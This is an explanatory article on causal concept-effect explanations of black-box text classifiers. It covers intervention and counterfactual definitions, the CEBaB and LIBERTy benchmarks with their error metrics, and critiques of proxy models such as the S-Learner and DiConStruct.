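# Proxy models that emulate a classifier's responses to concept interventions, and the role of unobserved concepts

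## Classifiers, concepts and concept interventions

A text classifier takes a piece of text and returns a score for each of several categories. Organisations use classifiers to screen CVs or to estimate from a review how satisfied a customer was. Most current classifiers are neural networks with millions or billions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell by looking at those numbers why one review was rated two stars and another four. A classifier counts as a black box when the person explaining it can submit inputs and see outputs but doesn't use its internal workings. N denotes a black-box classifier from here on.

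Some explanations describe N's behaviour in terms of concepts. A concept is a human-understandable property of an input that takes one of a few values. In a restaurant review, for instance, the writer may praise the food, criticise it or not mention it. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, give the usual reason for using concepts. Importance weights on single pixels only show which parts of one image matter, while people tend to reason in broader categories. A concept-based explanation answers questions such as "what would the classifier's output have been if the service had been better and nothing else had changed?"

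A proxy model is a second model that researchers train to predict the answers to such questions about N. Whether its predictions are good depends on exactly what the questions mean, and defining them requires some terms from causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with causes and effects.

### A review and the process behind it

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck et al., 2022), a benchmark of restaurant reviews and edited versions of them, illustrates the idea with a toy review: "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." Food and ambiance are positive, service is negative, and noise is "unknown" because the text does not mention it. The review has a rating of four stars out of five. If the waiter were friendly and everything else stayed the same, the rating would be five stars. If the lobster were terrible and the waiter still rude, it would be two. These are the kind of ratings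 people give. The classifier N may react differently to the same changes, and the explanation has to capture N's reactions correctly.

Behind the review stands a process, which a causal graph represents as variables joined by arrows from cause to effect. It starts with a state of the world, U: the evening in question, with its kitchen, its staff and its diner. U sets the values of the concepts. The concepts, together with a writing factor V (how this diner happens to put things), produce the text X. N then takes X as input and returns its scores. In one line:

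U → concepts → X → N(X), with a further arrow V → X.

The final arrow differs from the others because anyone can run N on any text and record the result, whereas the process that leads from a real evening to a real review is complicated and mostly unobserved. The graph also relies on a strong assumption, made in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (Wu, D'Oosterlink and colleagues, 2022), that U influences the text only through the listed concepts. This assumption is false if the price of the meal also affects what people write and nobody has labelled price.

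### Intervention, counterfactual and confounding

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, regardless of its usual causes. Each variable in the graph has an equation that computes it from its direct causes. The intervention do(service = good) replaces the equation for service with the constant "good" and removes the arrows into service (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020, *Algorithmic Recourse*). The text and N's output on it then change accordingly, because they are downstream of service, while variables that service does not cause stay the same.

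A counterfactual applies an intervention to one particular case. It keeps U and V at their actual values, so the diner, the evening and the way of writing stay the same, and changes only the service. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of counterfactual. The textual counterfactual is the review the diner would have written, and the prediction counterfactual is N's output on that review.

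Confounding arises when two variables share a cause. A well-run restaurant tends to have both a good kitchen and civil waiters, so U affects food and service in the same direction, and reviews that praise one tend to praise the other. Somebody who compares N's outputs on reviews that praise the food with its outputs on reviews that criticise it will therefore attribute some of the effect of service to the food.

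These ideas correspond to the three rungs of the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) phrase the rungs as questions. Does A correlate with B? Does changing A change B? For this input, would changing A have changed B? The question about the rude waiter is on the third and highest rung. Evidence for an answer on one rung does not settle the question on the rung above.

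### Why nobody ever observes the counterfactual text

The effect of a treatment on one unit is the difference between the unit's response with the treatment and its response without it, and nobody can observe both. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. His example is a fourth-grader who spends a year on either a new arithmetic programme or the standard one. We can observe the child's test score at the end of that year, but not the score the same child would have got from the other programme.

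Holland described two ways around this. One is to assume that a unit behaves the same at different times, as people do when they flick a light switch on and off and conclude that the switch controls the light. The other is to estimate the average effect over a population instead of the effect on a single unit, giving each treatment to some of the units. Both depend on assumptions that researchers usually cannot test with the data.

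The classifier N is a fixed program that returns the same scores for the same text every time, and one can run it on two texts as easily as on one. But N's counterfactual output depends on the counterfactual review, which is upstream of N in the graph, and the diner with the rude waiter wrote only the review about the rude waiter. As Wu and colleagues point out, the problem therefore persists even though the network is deterministic and fully observable.

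Researchers instead use an approximate counterfactual, a real text that stands in for the missing one. It may be the original review after a person has rewritten the line about the waiter, or another diner's review that matches the original on every other concept. Toker and colleagues make the whole process artificial. They write down the equations that set the concepts, have a large language model turn the concept values into text, and fix all the sources of randomness. They can then change one concept, run the process again and obtain the exact counterfactual. Because the texts are synthetic, the counterfactuals are exact only for the artificial process, not for real diners.

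### The effect on one input and the average effect

The individual causal concept effect, or ICaCE, is the change in N's output on one input when one concept changes from value c to value c′. For a text x that arose from the state of affairs u, Abraham and colleagues define it as

ICaCE(x, c → c′) = E[ N(X) | do(C = c′, U = u) ] − N(x).

The first term is the expectation, E, of N's output over the reviews that the same evening could have produced with the concept at its new value. The expectation is needed because one evening can lead to more than one wording. The second term is N's output on the actual review. Toker and colleagues also hold the writing conditions fixed, which leaves a single counterfactual text, so no averaging is needed. N usually returns one probability per category, so the effect is a list of changes, one for each star rating. In practice, researchers replace the first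 term with N's output on an approximate counterfactual and subtract the second term.

The average version came earlier. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, defined it for image classifiers:

CaCE(c → c′) = E[ N(X) | do(C = c′) ] − E[ N(X) | do(C = c) ].

Here the expectation is taken over all evenings, with none held fixed. Abraham and colleagues estimated this quantity for a version of the language model BERT that they had fine-tuned to predict stars. Changing the food from negative to positive raised the predicted rating by 1.90 stars on average, and the same change to service raised it by 1.42. For human raters of CEBaB's texts, the increases were 1.84 stars for food and 0.98 for service. The classifier therefore gave food about the same weight as people did but gave service more, which is the kind of difference an explanation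 should reveal.

An average can also hide effects on individual inputs. If a change raises N's score on half of the inputs and lowers it by the same amount on the other half, the CaCE is zero even though the concept affects every score. Abraham and colleagues chose the individual effect as their main measure because they think the practical question is usually why a model gave this output for this input.

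### Why a difference in averages is not enough

Without intervening, one can subtract N's average output on inputs that lack the concept from its average output on inputs that have it. Goyal and colleagues call this difference ConExp, for conditional expectation. It has the same form as the CaCE, but without the do-operators.

Their argument against it uses street photographs. Suppose cars and bicycles often appear together in a dataset, with a correlation of 0.8, but a good bicycle classifier has learned not to rely on the cars. Editing the cars out of the pictures would hardly change its output, but its average score for "bicycle" would still be much higher on pictures with cars, because those pictures usually contain bicycles.

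They then tested the point on images of a single bar, which the classifier had to label as horizontal or vertical. Each bar was red or green, and they controlled how often each colour went with each orientation. They could recolour any bar without changing the rest of the image, so they could compute the true effect of colour. The first four columns below give their settings and results. The last column is a calculation of the difference in averages that a perfectly accurate classifier would produce if colour had no effect on it, assuming equal numbers of horizontal and vertical bars.

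| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | True effect of colour | Difference in averages | Difference expected with no colour effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.64 |

The last two columns are nearly equal, so the difference in averages mostly measures how colour and orientation go together in the images, which we could work out without running the classifier. In the third row, the network does depend on colour, with a true effect of 0.58, yet a network that ignored colour would have scored almost the same. This is a toy case with a very accurate classifier and one dominant confounder, so the failure is about as clear as it could be. But reviews have the same structure, with U as the common cause.

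Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that their definition assumes one can change a single concept and leave the others alone. This assumption fails when concepts exclude one another. For example, if "daytime" and "night-time" are separate concepts, changing a photograph from night-time to daytime changes both.

### Changing the world, editing the input, changing an internal state

The phrase "concept intervention" covers three different operations in this literature, and they can give different answers.

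Changing the world means that the service really was better that evening, with whatever followed from it. Karimi and colleagues use a loan example to show how much these consequences can matter. A bank's program grants a loan when salary plus five times the account balance reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 comes to $200,000 and is refused. If one edits only the salary on the form, it has to rise by $25,000. But if the applicant saves 30% of any salary, a real rise of $10,000 also adds $3,000 to the balance, and the total reaches $225,000.

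Editing the input means changing the text and running N again. For example, someone rewrites the line about the waiter and leaves the part about the lobster unchanged. A large language model can also make the edits, as *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023) describes. The paper estimates the effects of 24 concept interventions on five models. An edit matches a change in the world only to the extent that the editor correctly guesses what the diner would have written after that change. Some concepts are hard to edit this way. Goyal and colleagues mention the effect of "male" on a classifier that detects doctors, where the ideal edit would replace each man with a woman in the same clothes and position.

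Changing an internal state means overwriting some of the numbers that a neural network computes between its input and output, while leaving the input unchanged. Yeh and colleagues describe networks in which one layer consists only of concept scores, so that a user can raise the score for "service" by hand and see how the output changes. The causal order is then input → concept → output, whereas for Goyal and colleagues it is concept → input → output. This kind of change requires access to the network's internal states, so it cannot be made in a black-box N, but it can be made in a proxy because whoever builds the proxy has access to all of it.

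Studies of proxy models involve all three kinds of intervention. The ICaCE is defined as the effect that a change in the world has on N's output through the text. Researchers measure it by editing the text, and some proxies then predict the measured value by changing their own internal state. A proxy's agreement with that value is only as informative as the edits are accurate.

Even a perfectly estimated ICaCE describes only how N behaves. A large effect of service on N's star rating shows that N's output depends on what reviews convey about service, but not that good service makes diners happier. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examines when a change in a model's prediction also reveals a direct cause of the real outcome. It finds that this requires further conditions, with particular limits when some features are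 unobserved.

### A toy classifier

A very small classifier makes it possible to check later claims by hand. It has two concepts, food and service, each worth +1 when good and −1 when bad, and it computes

score = 2 × food + 1 × service.

Changing food from bad to good raises the food term from −2 to +2, so the effect of that intervention is 4. The effect of the same change in service is 2. The lobster review, with good food and bad service, gets a score of 2 − 1 = 1, and changing the service to good would raise it to 3. Because the score is a sum, each effect is the same for every review, so the individual and average effects are equal, which is rarely true of real classifiers.

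Confounding occurs even in this example. Suppose that in the available reviews food and service are always both good or both bad. Reviews with good food then score 3 and reviews with bad food score −3. The difference in averages is 6, which is the true effect of food (4) plus the effect of service (2).

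## How explanations of concept effects are scored

The toy classifier's true effects can be calculated from its formula. For a real classifier N, researchers need pairs of texts that differ in one concept, so they can run N on both and measure how its output changes. They score an explanation method by how closely it predicts that change from the first text alone. CEBaB supplies such pairs, and most published scores for proxy models come from it.

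### How crowdworkers built CEBaB

Abraham and colleagues started with 2,299 OpenTable reviews of 1,084 restaurants. They gave crowdworkers a review and an editing goal, such as making the food negative or hiding any opinion of the service, and asked them to change nothing else. Including the edits, the collection has 15,089 texts, each labeled positive, negative or unknown for four concepts (food, service, ambiance and noise).

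Five workers judged each concept in each text, and five rated each text from one to five stars. A label counts as the majority if at least three of the five workers chose it. The majority label matched the goal of the edit for 99% of the edits, and 88% of the texts had a majority star rating.

The unit of evaluation is the edit pair, which is two texts that come from the same original review and differ in the label of only one concept. A pair can be the original and an edit, or two edits.

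All texts that descend from one review stay in the same split (training, development or test), because otherwise a model could be tested on a near-copy of a review it was trained on. If any text in a group lacks a majority label, the whole group goes into the training data, so the test texts have unambiguous labels. Texts by the same worker can still appear in several splits. Abraham and colleagues checked whether this matters by training a model to recognise which of ten frequent workers had written a text. It was right 14% of the time, against 10% for guessing.

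Of the two training sets, the inclusive one contains all 11,728 training texts, originals and edits, for researchers who want to build methods that learn from edited pairs. The exclusive one contains 1,755 texts, one from each group. Abraham and colleagues trained the classifiers they wanted to explain on the exclusive set because a model trained on a review together with its edits could learn a concept's effect just by comparing them, and because few organisations have such pairs for their own data.

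### The error score and its three distances

For a pair of texts x and x′, the measured effect is N(x′) − N(x), which stands in for the ICaCE. The explanation method returns its own estimate of the effect. The ICaCE-Error is the average distance between the two over a set D of pairs:

ICaCE-Error = (1/|D|) × Σ Dist( N(x′) − N(x), estimate(x, c → c′) ).

Both quantities are vectors with one number per category, and Abraham and colleagues report three distances between them. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance. The cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so it is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposite. The difference of norms compares only their lengths.

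Suppose N sorts reviews into low, middle and high, and returns the probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for the original text and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) for the edited text. The measured effect is the second minus the first, (−0.5, 0, 0.5), which has a length of about 0.71. Three made-up estimates score as follows.

| Estimate | Values | L2 | Cosine | Difference of norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, too small | (−0.2, 0, 0.2) | 0.42 | 0 | 0.42 |
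| Right size, wrong category | (−0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0 |
| No effect | (0, 0, 0) | 0.71 | undefined | 0.71 |

The "too small" estimate gets a perfect cosine distance although it predicts only 40% of the change. The "wrong category" estimate gets a perfect difference of norms. L2 measures both direction and size, but it scores the "wrong category" estimate no better than a prediction of no change, even though that estimate correctly predicts that probability leaves the low category. L2 also depends on how much N's output changes. If the change is small, any estimate close to zero has a small error, so L2 scores for different classifiers are not directly comparable.

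None of the three distances uses the order of the categories. Suppose all of N's probability moves from one star to five. An estimate that it all moves to four stars then has the same error, on all three distances, as an estimate that it all moves to two.

### What the 2022 comparison found

Abraham and colleagues tested six published methods on classifiers built from BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and an LSTM, an older type of neural network for text. Two of the methods need only N's outputs: ConExp, the difference in averages, and the S-Learner, a regression on the concept labels. The other four go inside N or its training:

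- TCAV finds a direction in N's internal representation that separates texts with a concept from texts without it, and measures how sensitive each output is to a small step in that direction.
- ConceptSHAP divides the credit for a prediction among the concepts with Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint payoff.
- INLP repeatedly trains linear classifiers to detect a concept in the representation and deletes whatever they pick up.
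- CausaLM trains a new version of the language model whose representation should lose the concept but keep a confounding one.

They also added a simple baseline, label matching. It works out which labels the edited text ought to have, draws some other diner's review with those labels, and subtracts N's output on the original from N's output on that review. The results for the BERT classifier with five star ratings were these (lower is better):

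| Method | Needs from N | Concept information at test time | L2 | Cosine | Difference of norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label matching | outputs | all labels, old and new value | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| S-Learner | outputs | all labels, old and new value | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| ConExp | outputs | old and new value | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| INLP | weights | none | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| CausaLM | training procedure | none | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
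| TCAV | weights | none | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| ConceptSHAP | weights | none | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Two random probability lists, subtracted | nothing | none | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Label matching had the smallest difference of norms and was within 0.02 of the best cosine distance. Only the S-Learner clearly beat it on L2. Abraham and colleagues considered this a starkly negative result for the field, since a baseline that uses another diner's review had matched or beaten nearly every purpose-built method.

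However, some methods had more information than others. TCAV and ConceptSHAP do not receive the new value of the concept, so they cannot distinguish a change from bad to good service from a change that removes any mention of service. INLP and CausaLM can only estimate what happens when a concept is removed. Label matching and the S-Learner receive the direction of the change and predicted labels for all four concepts. These differences in information account for some of the gap in the table. None of the methods learned from the edited training texts, as causal proxy models later did.

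The L2 column also looks worse on closer inspection. TCAV's L2 distance (0.82) and difference of norms (0.78) are nearly equal, and its cosine distance is at chance. These values are consistent with TCAV estimates close to zero. In that case, always predicting "no effect" would give an L2 error of roughly 0.8. This is an inference from the averages, since Abraham and colleagues did not list such a baseline. If it is right, only the S-Learner was clearly better on L2 than always predicting no effect.

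### Why a random text scores so well

In the appendix of their paper on causal proxy models, Wu and colleagues include a baseline that ignores the concept. It draws any text from the training set, runs N on it and subtracts N's output on the original text. Even so, it beat the best method of the 2022 comparison on cosine distance for all four classifiers.

| Classifier | Random text | Label matching | Average effect | Best 2022 result |
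|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| RoBERTa | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| GPT-2 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| LSTM | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.64 |

The average-effect estimate is the mean change in N's output over training pairs with the same intervention, so it is the same for every review. Wu and colleagues obtained the label-matching and average-effect scores without human edits. Adding the edited texts to the pool improves the scores for BERT to 0.56 for label matching and 0.69 for the average effect, but the random text still scores best at 0.53.

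The following explanation is also an inference, drawn from the formulas. The measured effect is N(x′) − N(x), and the random-text estimate is N(r) − N(x), where r is the random text. Both subtract N(x), so they partly agree whatever r is. Suppose N assigns probability 1 to two stars for the original, four stars for the edited text and five stars for the random text. The measured effect is then −1 at two stars and +1 at four, and the estimate is −1 at two stars and +1 at five. Their cosine similarity is 0.5, so their cosine distance is also 0.5, even though the estimate contains no information about the concept. This is close to the observed 0.53. Abraham and colleagues' random baseline subtracts one random list of probabilities from another. It has no term in common with the measured effect and scores 1.00.

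Another result from Wu and colleagues fits this account. They scored a proxy with random weights that was never trained on the counterfactual task. It was useless as a classifier, with a macro-F1 (an accuracy measure averaged over the categories) of 0.08 for BERT. Its estimate, which was its own output minus N(x), had a cosine distance of 0.52. They also replaced the proxy with the unmodified N and swapped part of N's internal state. The output presumably stayed near N(x), so subtracting N(x) would have removed most of the shared term, and the cosine distance was 0.86. The same test on GPT-2 gave 0.61, which fits the account less well.

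Label matching also subtracts N(x), so it is harder to explain why it does worse than a random text. A plausible reason is that a review with the same labels on three of the four concepts often gets nearly the same output as the original. The difference between the two outputs is then small, and its direction depends on incidental differences in wording. The average-effect estimate is built from real measurements of the right intervention, but it never uses N(x) for the review in question, and it scores worst of all.

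An explanation method can legitimately use N(x), since anybody can run N on the original. If N already gives a review one star, its rating can only go up. But cosine distance does not separate this knowledge of the starting point from knowledge of the concept. For any method that subtracts N(x), as the causal proxy models do, the sensible comparison is therefore about 0.53, not 1.00. On the other two distances, label matching beats the random text for BERT, though only slightly on L2 distance (0.81 against 0.84). Its difference of norms is 0.44, against 0.55 for the random text. The average effect also has an L2 distance of 0.81, but its difference of norms is 0.62, which is worse than the random text's.

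### What an edit changes besides its target

All of these scores treat the edited text as ground truth. The four labels can show whether an edit meant to change the food also changed the service, but not whether it changed something unlabelled.

Abraham and colleagues print eight randomly chosen edit pairs, and at least two of them change more than the target concept. One pair, about ambiance, consists of "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" Three of five labellers called the ambiance negative in the first text, and three of five called it unknown in the second. The pair therefore counts as the removal of an opinion about ambiance, although the diner's verdict on the whole visit has reversed and the majority rating rises from one star to five. In a pair about noise, "this is a HOTEL restaurant" becomes "this is an extremely loud restaurant".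 The edit adds the noise but also deletes the mention of a hotel, for which CEBaB has no label. A method that correctly predicted the effect of noise alone would be penalised on this pair.

Eight pairs are too few to show how common this is, but the size of the edits gives some reason for concern. Abraham and colleagues measured how many characters each edit changed relative to the length of the longer text, and the distribution peaks at about 0.28 and 0.77. Edits near the upper peak change most of the review.

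Different workers also edit the same review differently when given the same goal. CEBaB contains two separate edits for 176 combinations of review and goal, so the effect of this variation can be checked directly. In 132 of these pairs, both edits had a majority star rating, and most of these ratings differed by at most one star. The average ratings were even closer. Abraham and colleagues conclude that this variation has no major impact on the final rating.

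That is more reassuring about the star ratings than about the ICaCE-Error. The distances ignore the order of the stars, so if a classifier confidently gave one edit four stars and the other five, its outputs would be 1.41 apart on L2, the largest distance possible. The published check compares human ratings, not N's outputs, so it does not show how much error a perfect explanation would still have. That error must be above zero because the ICaCE averages over the possible wordings, while the benchmark uses only one.

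### LIBERTy: counterfactuals from a written-down process

LIBERTy, the 2026 benchmark by Toker and colleagues, replaces the human editor with the artificial process described earlier, using GPT-4o to write the counterfactuals. Its three datasets contain interviews between a hospital's HR department and a nurse, from which N predicts exposure to workplace violence; medical forum posts, from which N predicts a disease; and personal statements, from which N rates job applicants. The texts average more than 300 words. Each causal graph has at least eight concepts, and the test sets hold between 932 and 1,317 pairs.

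The concepts influence one another, so changing one can change others. In the nurse dataset the department is a number from 0 (family practice) to 3 (emergency), computed as

department = round(0.5 × gender + 0.4 × race + 0.4 + noise),

where gender is 0 for female and 1 for male. Take a male nurse whose race has code 0 and whose noise term is 0.8. The sum is 1.7, which rounds to 2, the psychiatric department. Change the gender to female, keep the noise, and the sum is 1.2, which rounds to 1, intensive care. The counterfactual interview is therefore about a woman in intensive care, and the measured effect of gender includes whatever follows from the new department. A CEBaB editor has instructions to leave everything else alone.

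To keep the two texts alike, GPT-4o gets the same invented persona and text template for both and always picks the most probable next word. It can still alter other details. In a published example of this change, the nurse is called James in the original text but has no name in the counterfactual. The benchmark's definition counts N's response to the missing name as part of the effect of gender.

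Toker and colleagues score methods in two ways. The error distance is the mean of the three distances used for CEBaB. Order-faithfulness, a new metric, tests whether a method correctly ranks the effects of two concept changes to the same text. It is the share of categories in which the measured and estimated differences between the two effects have the same sign. A perfect method scores 1, and guessing the signs would score about 0.5. Order-faithfulness also avoids the problem with the random text. Subtracting one effect from the other cancels N(x), so information about N(x) doesn't improve a method's score.

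They tested eight methods on three fine-tuned models (DeBERTa, T5 and Qwen-2.5) and two larger language models that received only a prompt (Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o). Seven of the methods give estimates for single texts:

| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching on embeddings from a model fine-tuned for the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
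| Matching on predicted concept labels | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching on general sentence embeddings | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching on embeddings from a model without fine-tuning | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Edits by a large language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| LEACE, which erases a concept from N's internal state (disease data only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The winning method looks for texts that have the new concept value and are represented similarly to the original by a DeBERTa model fine-tuned to predict the same outcome as the classifier N. It did best by far when N was also a fine-tuned DeBERTa, with an error distance of 0.16 and an order-faithfulness of 0.88, compared with 0.48 and 0.70 when N was GPT-4o. Part of its lead probably comes from using a near-copy of the classifier.

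Edits by a language model do poorly on LIBERTy, but the 2023 work on LLM-generated counterfactuals found that they beat matching on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues think the difference arises because CEBaB uses human-written counterfactuals. People and language models both make small local edits, so a method can score well on CEBaB by editing as a person would. Toker and colleagues even say that evaluation on human edits does not assess causal effects at all. That seems too strong, because a careful edit that changes only the service does measure how N reacts to service. But the two benchmarks do measure different things, since on LIBERTy the editing model (Gemini 1.5 Pro) has to guess how a change of gender alters a nurse's department without seeing the equations.

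Toker and colleagues write that the best editing prompt held confounders fixed and let the concepts downstream of the change vary, and they used it throughout. But in their own comparison on the job applicants, the prompt that held every other concept fixed did better, with an error of 0.54 against 0.57 and an order-faithfulness of 0.58 against 0.54. The difference is too small to make the edits perform as well as matching, but the reported figures may understate how well the edits can perform.

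Matching and the language model's edits perform almost equally well on the cruder task of naming the most influential concepts. Toker and colleagues list the true top three concepts for one model on each of three datasets. The best of the matching methods found seven of these nine concepts, and the language model's edits found six.

Thirteen annotators checked the synthetic texts and could find or infer 94% of the concept values overall, but only 85% in the job-applicant texts. Toker and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o filters socially sensitive content in those texts. If a text never conveys the applicant's race, changing the race may not change anything that N can respond to, and the measured effect will be small for a reason unrelated to N.

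Toker and colleagues picked eight methods that had done well on CEBaB and had user-friendly code. Neither the S-Learner nor a causal proxy model is among them.

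## Why matching a classifier's outputs is not enough

The ICaCE-Error scores a proxy P on its predictions about changed inputs. Many papers on surrogate explainers use an easier test that measures a different property, namely how closely the outputs of N and P agree on ordinary inputs.

Factual fidelity is the agreement between P(x) and N(x) on unmodified inputs. Counterfactual fidelity is the agreement between the change that P predicts for a concept intervention and the actual change in N's output, N(x′) − N(x). A low ICaCE-Error means high counterfactual fidelity.

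A proxy can match the toy classifier N, 2 × food + 1 × service, on every available review and still mispredict the effect of changing a concept. Suppose again that food and service are always both good or both bad in these reviews. The proxy 3 × food then returns 3 or −3 on every review, exactly as N does, so its factual fidelity is perfect. But it predicts that changing food from bad to good raises the score by 6, when the true increase is 4, and that the same change in service has no effect, when the true increase is 2. Any proxy whose two weights add up to 3 fits the reviews equally well. One such proxy, 5 × food − 2 × service, predicts that better service lowers the score by 4.

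More reviews in which food and service agree would not help, and a few in which they disagree would barely change the average error. If they disagree in 2% of the reviews, the proxy 3 × food is off by 2 points on each of those and exact on the rest. Its average error is only 0.04 on a scale from −3 to 3, but its estimate of food's effect is still 50% too high.

Conversely, a proxy can match every change in N's score while getting every output wrong, for example by always returning N's score plus one.

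### Distillation

Distillation is the training of one model on another model's outputs. Someone runs N on each training text, records the probability it assigns to each category, and adjusts P until its probabilities are close to N's. These probabilities carry more information than a single label: "60% four stars, 30% five stars" reveals that N nearly gave the higher rating. The usual loss is

loss = CE( N(x), P(x) ),

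where CE, the cross-entropy, is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are equal. Wu and colleagues use a smoothed version of it as one part of their training objective.

The loss is computed on one text at a time and never on the difference between two texts. Even if distillation made P equal N on every possible text, P would not help estimate the effect of service on the lobster review. Someone would first have to write the version with the friendly waiter, and anyone who had that version could run N on it directly. A proxy for concept interventions must therefore let a user set the concept's value without editing the text.

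### The S-Learner, step by step

The S-Learner has such a place because it predicts N's output from the concept labels alone. Abraham and colleagues adapted it from a method for estimating how the effect of a treatment varies between people. In the version that Wu and colleagues use, it works as follows:

1. A fine-tuned BERT model, B, predicts the review's labels for food, service, ambiance and noise.
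2. A logistic regression, LR, learns to predict N's output from those labels.
3. To estimate the effect of an intervention, the user changes one predicted label and leaves the other three alone.
4. The estimate is the regression's output with the new label minus its output with the old one.

In symbols, the estimate is LR( B(x) with C set to c′ ) − LR( B(x) ).

For the lobster review, the user would change the service label from negative to positive. The estimate depends only on the four labels, so two reviews with the same labels always get the same estimate. Changing service from negative to positive can have at most 27 different estimates, one for each combination of the other three labels.

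A logistic regression's estimate of one concept's effect depends on the values of the other concepts, because the regression passes its weighted sum through a curve that flattens near 0 and 1. For example, suppose a regression with two outcomes has the weighted sum 1 + 2 × food + 1 × service, where good is coded as 1 and bad as −1. Changing the service from bad to good raises the probability of the higher outcome from 0.88 to 0.98 when the food is good, and from 0.12 to 0.50 when the food is bad.

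The S-Learner subtracts its own prediction for the original text instead of N(x), so it lacks the automatic agreement that using N(x) gives a random text on cosine distance. This may be part of why the random text scored better.

For the estimate to be right, B must predict the labels correctly, and the regression must have roughly the right form. The other concepts must stay the same when one changes, which CEBaB's editors tried to ensure. There must also be no unlabelled concept that affects N and tends to occur together with a labelled one. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (2025) points out that existing causal explainers assume there is no such unmeasured confounding, and that this assumption fails for high-level features such as concepts.

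The data must also contain reviews in which the concepts take different values. In the toy reviews, food and service always have the same value, so a regression has no basis for dividing the total weight of 3 between them. Wu and colleagues used the standard scikit-learn logistic regression, which penalises large weights. A penalty of that kind would split the total evenly, regardless of N. Food and service would then each get a weight of 1.5 and an estimated effect of 3, when the true effects are 4 and 2.

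The S-Learner has been tested for counterfactual fidelity on CEBaB's edit pairs. Wu and colleagues also tried adding the human-edited texts to its training data. For BERT, this reduced its L2 error by only 0.01 and its cosine distance by 0.03, and for GPT-2 it brought no improvement. They conclude that extra texts help little unless the training objective explicitly includes predicting the counterfactual output. That is plausible, because the S-Learner treats an original and its edit as two unrelated texts. But a regression on four labels may be too simple to benefit from more data of any kind, so the experiment does not show that the objective explains the small gains.

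### DiConStruct: a surrogate with links between concepts

Moreira, Bono and colleagues (2024), in *DiConStruct*, also predict N's output through concepts, but they let the concepts influence one another. The user supplies a causal graph that connects the concepts and N's score. Experts can draw it, or a causal discovery algorithm can infer the arrows from data. A neural network then computes one background variable u for each concept from the input, and a penalty pushes these variables towards statistical independence. The value of each concept depends on its own background variable and on its parents in the graph:

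logit(concept k) = bias + logit(u for k) + Σ weight × logit(parent),

where the logit of a probability p is log( p / (1 − p) ). N's score gets a similar equation, without a background variable. All the parts train together to match the concept labels and N's scores.

To estimate an effect, the method keeps the background variables, cuts the arrows into the chosen concept, sets its value and recomputes the score. Moreira and colleagues call the result the total concept effect. However, they describe the last step as leaving all other concept predictions fixed. Taken literally, this removes any effect that passes through another concept, and such effects are a main reason to use a graph.

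They tested the method on 11,788 photographs of birds, where N detects warblers, and on private data from an online retailer, where N detects fraud. Their fidelity score is 1 minus the average absolute difference between the surrogate's score and N's. The test results below are for neural-network classifiers. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts, then predicts the output from those concepts alone.

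| Surrogate | Gets N's score as input | Fidelity, birds | Fidelity, fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiConStruct, same weights for all inputs | no | 94.3% | 96.6% |
| DiConStruct, weights computed per input | yes | 98.8% | 99.3% |
| Distilled concept bottleneck | no | 93.9% | 96.2% |
| Plain distillation, no concepts | no | 96.3% | 97.9% |

This is purely factual fidelity, and even a poor surrogate can score high on it. About 12.6% of the birds are warblers. If N's scores average roughly that share, a surrogate that returned zero for every photograph would have a fidelity of about 87%.

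The second row has a more serious problem because the surrogate receives the number it has to predict. Moreira and colleagues acknowledge that this is why its fidelity is higher. It also means that a perfect match barely constrains the predicted effects. Suppose two concepts are both present, each with a logit of 2, and N's score has a logit of 4. With no bias term, the weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) all reproduce N's score exactly. If the first concept is removed by setting its logit to −2, the surrogate's prediction of N's probability falls from 0.98 to 0.02 with the first pair of weights and to 0.50 with the second, but doesn't change with the third. A surrogate that sees N's score can choose among such weights separately for every input and still have a fidelity of 100%.

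Neither dataset has pairs of inputs that differ in one concept, so Moreira and colleagues could not compare a predicted effect with a measured one. As an example, they present an explanation of one transaction, in which a suspicious device contributes most to the fraud score. This explanation is sensible but could still be wrong about N.

### SurroCBM: a surrogate that finds its own concepts

Human labels are expensive, and *SurroCBM* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) does not use them. An encoder compresses each image into a few numbers, which serve as the concepts, and a decoder rebuilds the image from them. A penalty encourages the numbers to be independent. For each classifier being explained, a learned mask selects the relevant numbers, and a small decision tree predicts the classifier's output from them. People find out afterwards what each number means by changing it and looking at the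 decoded image.

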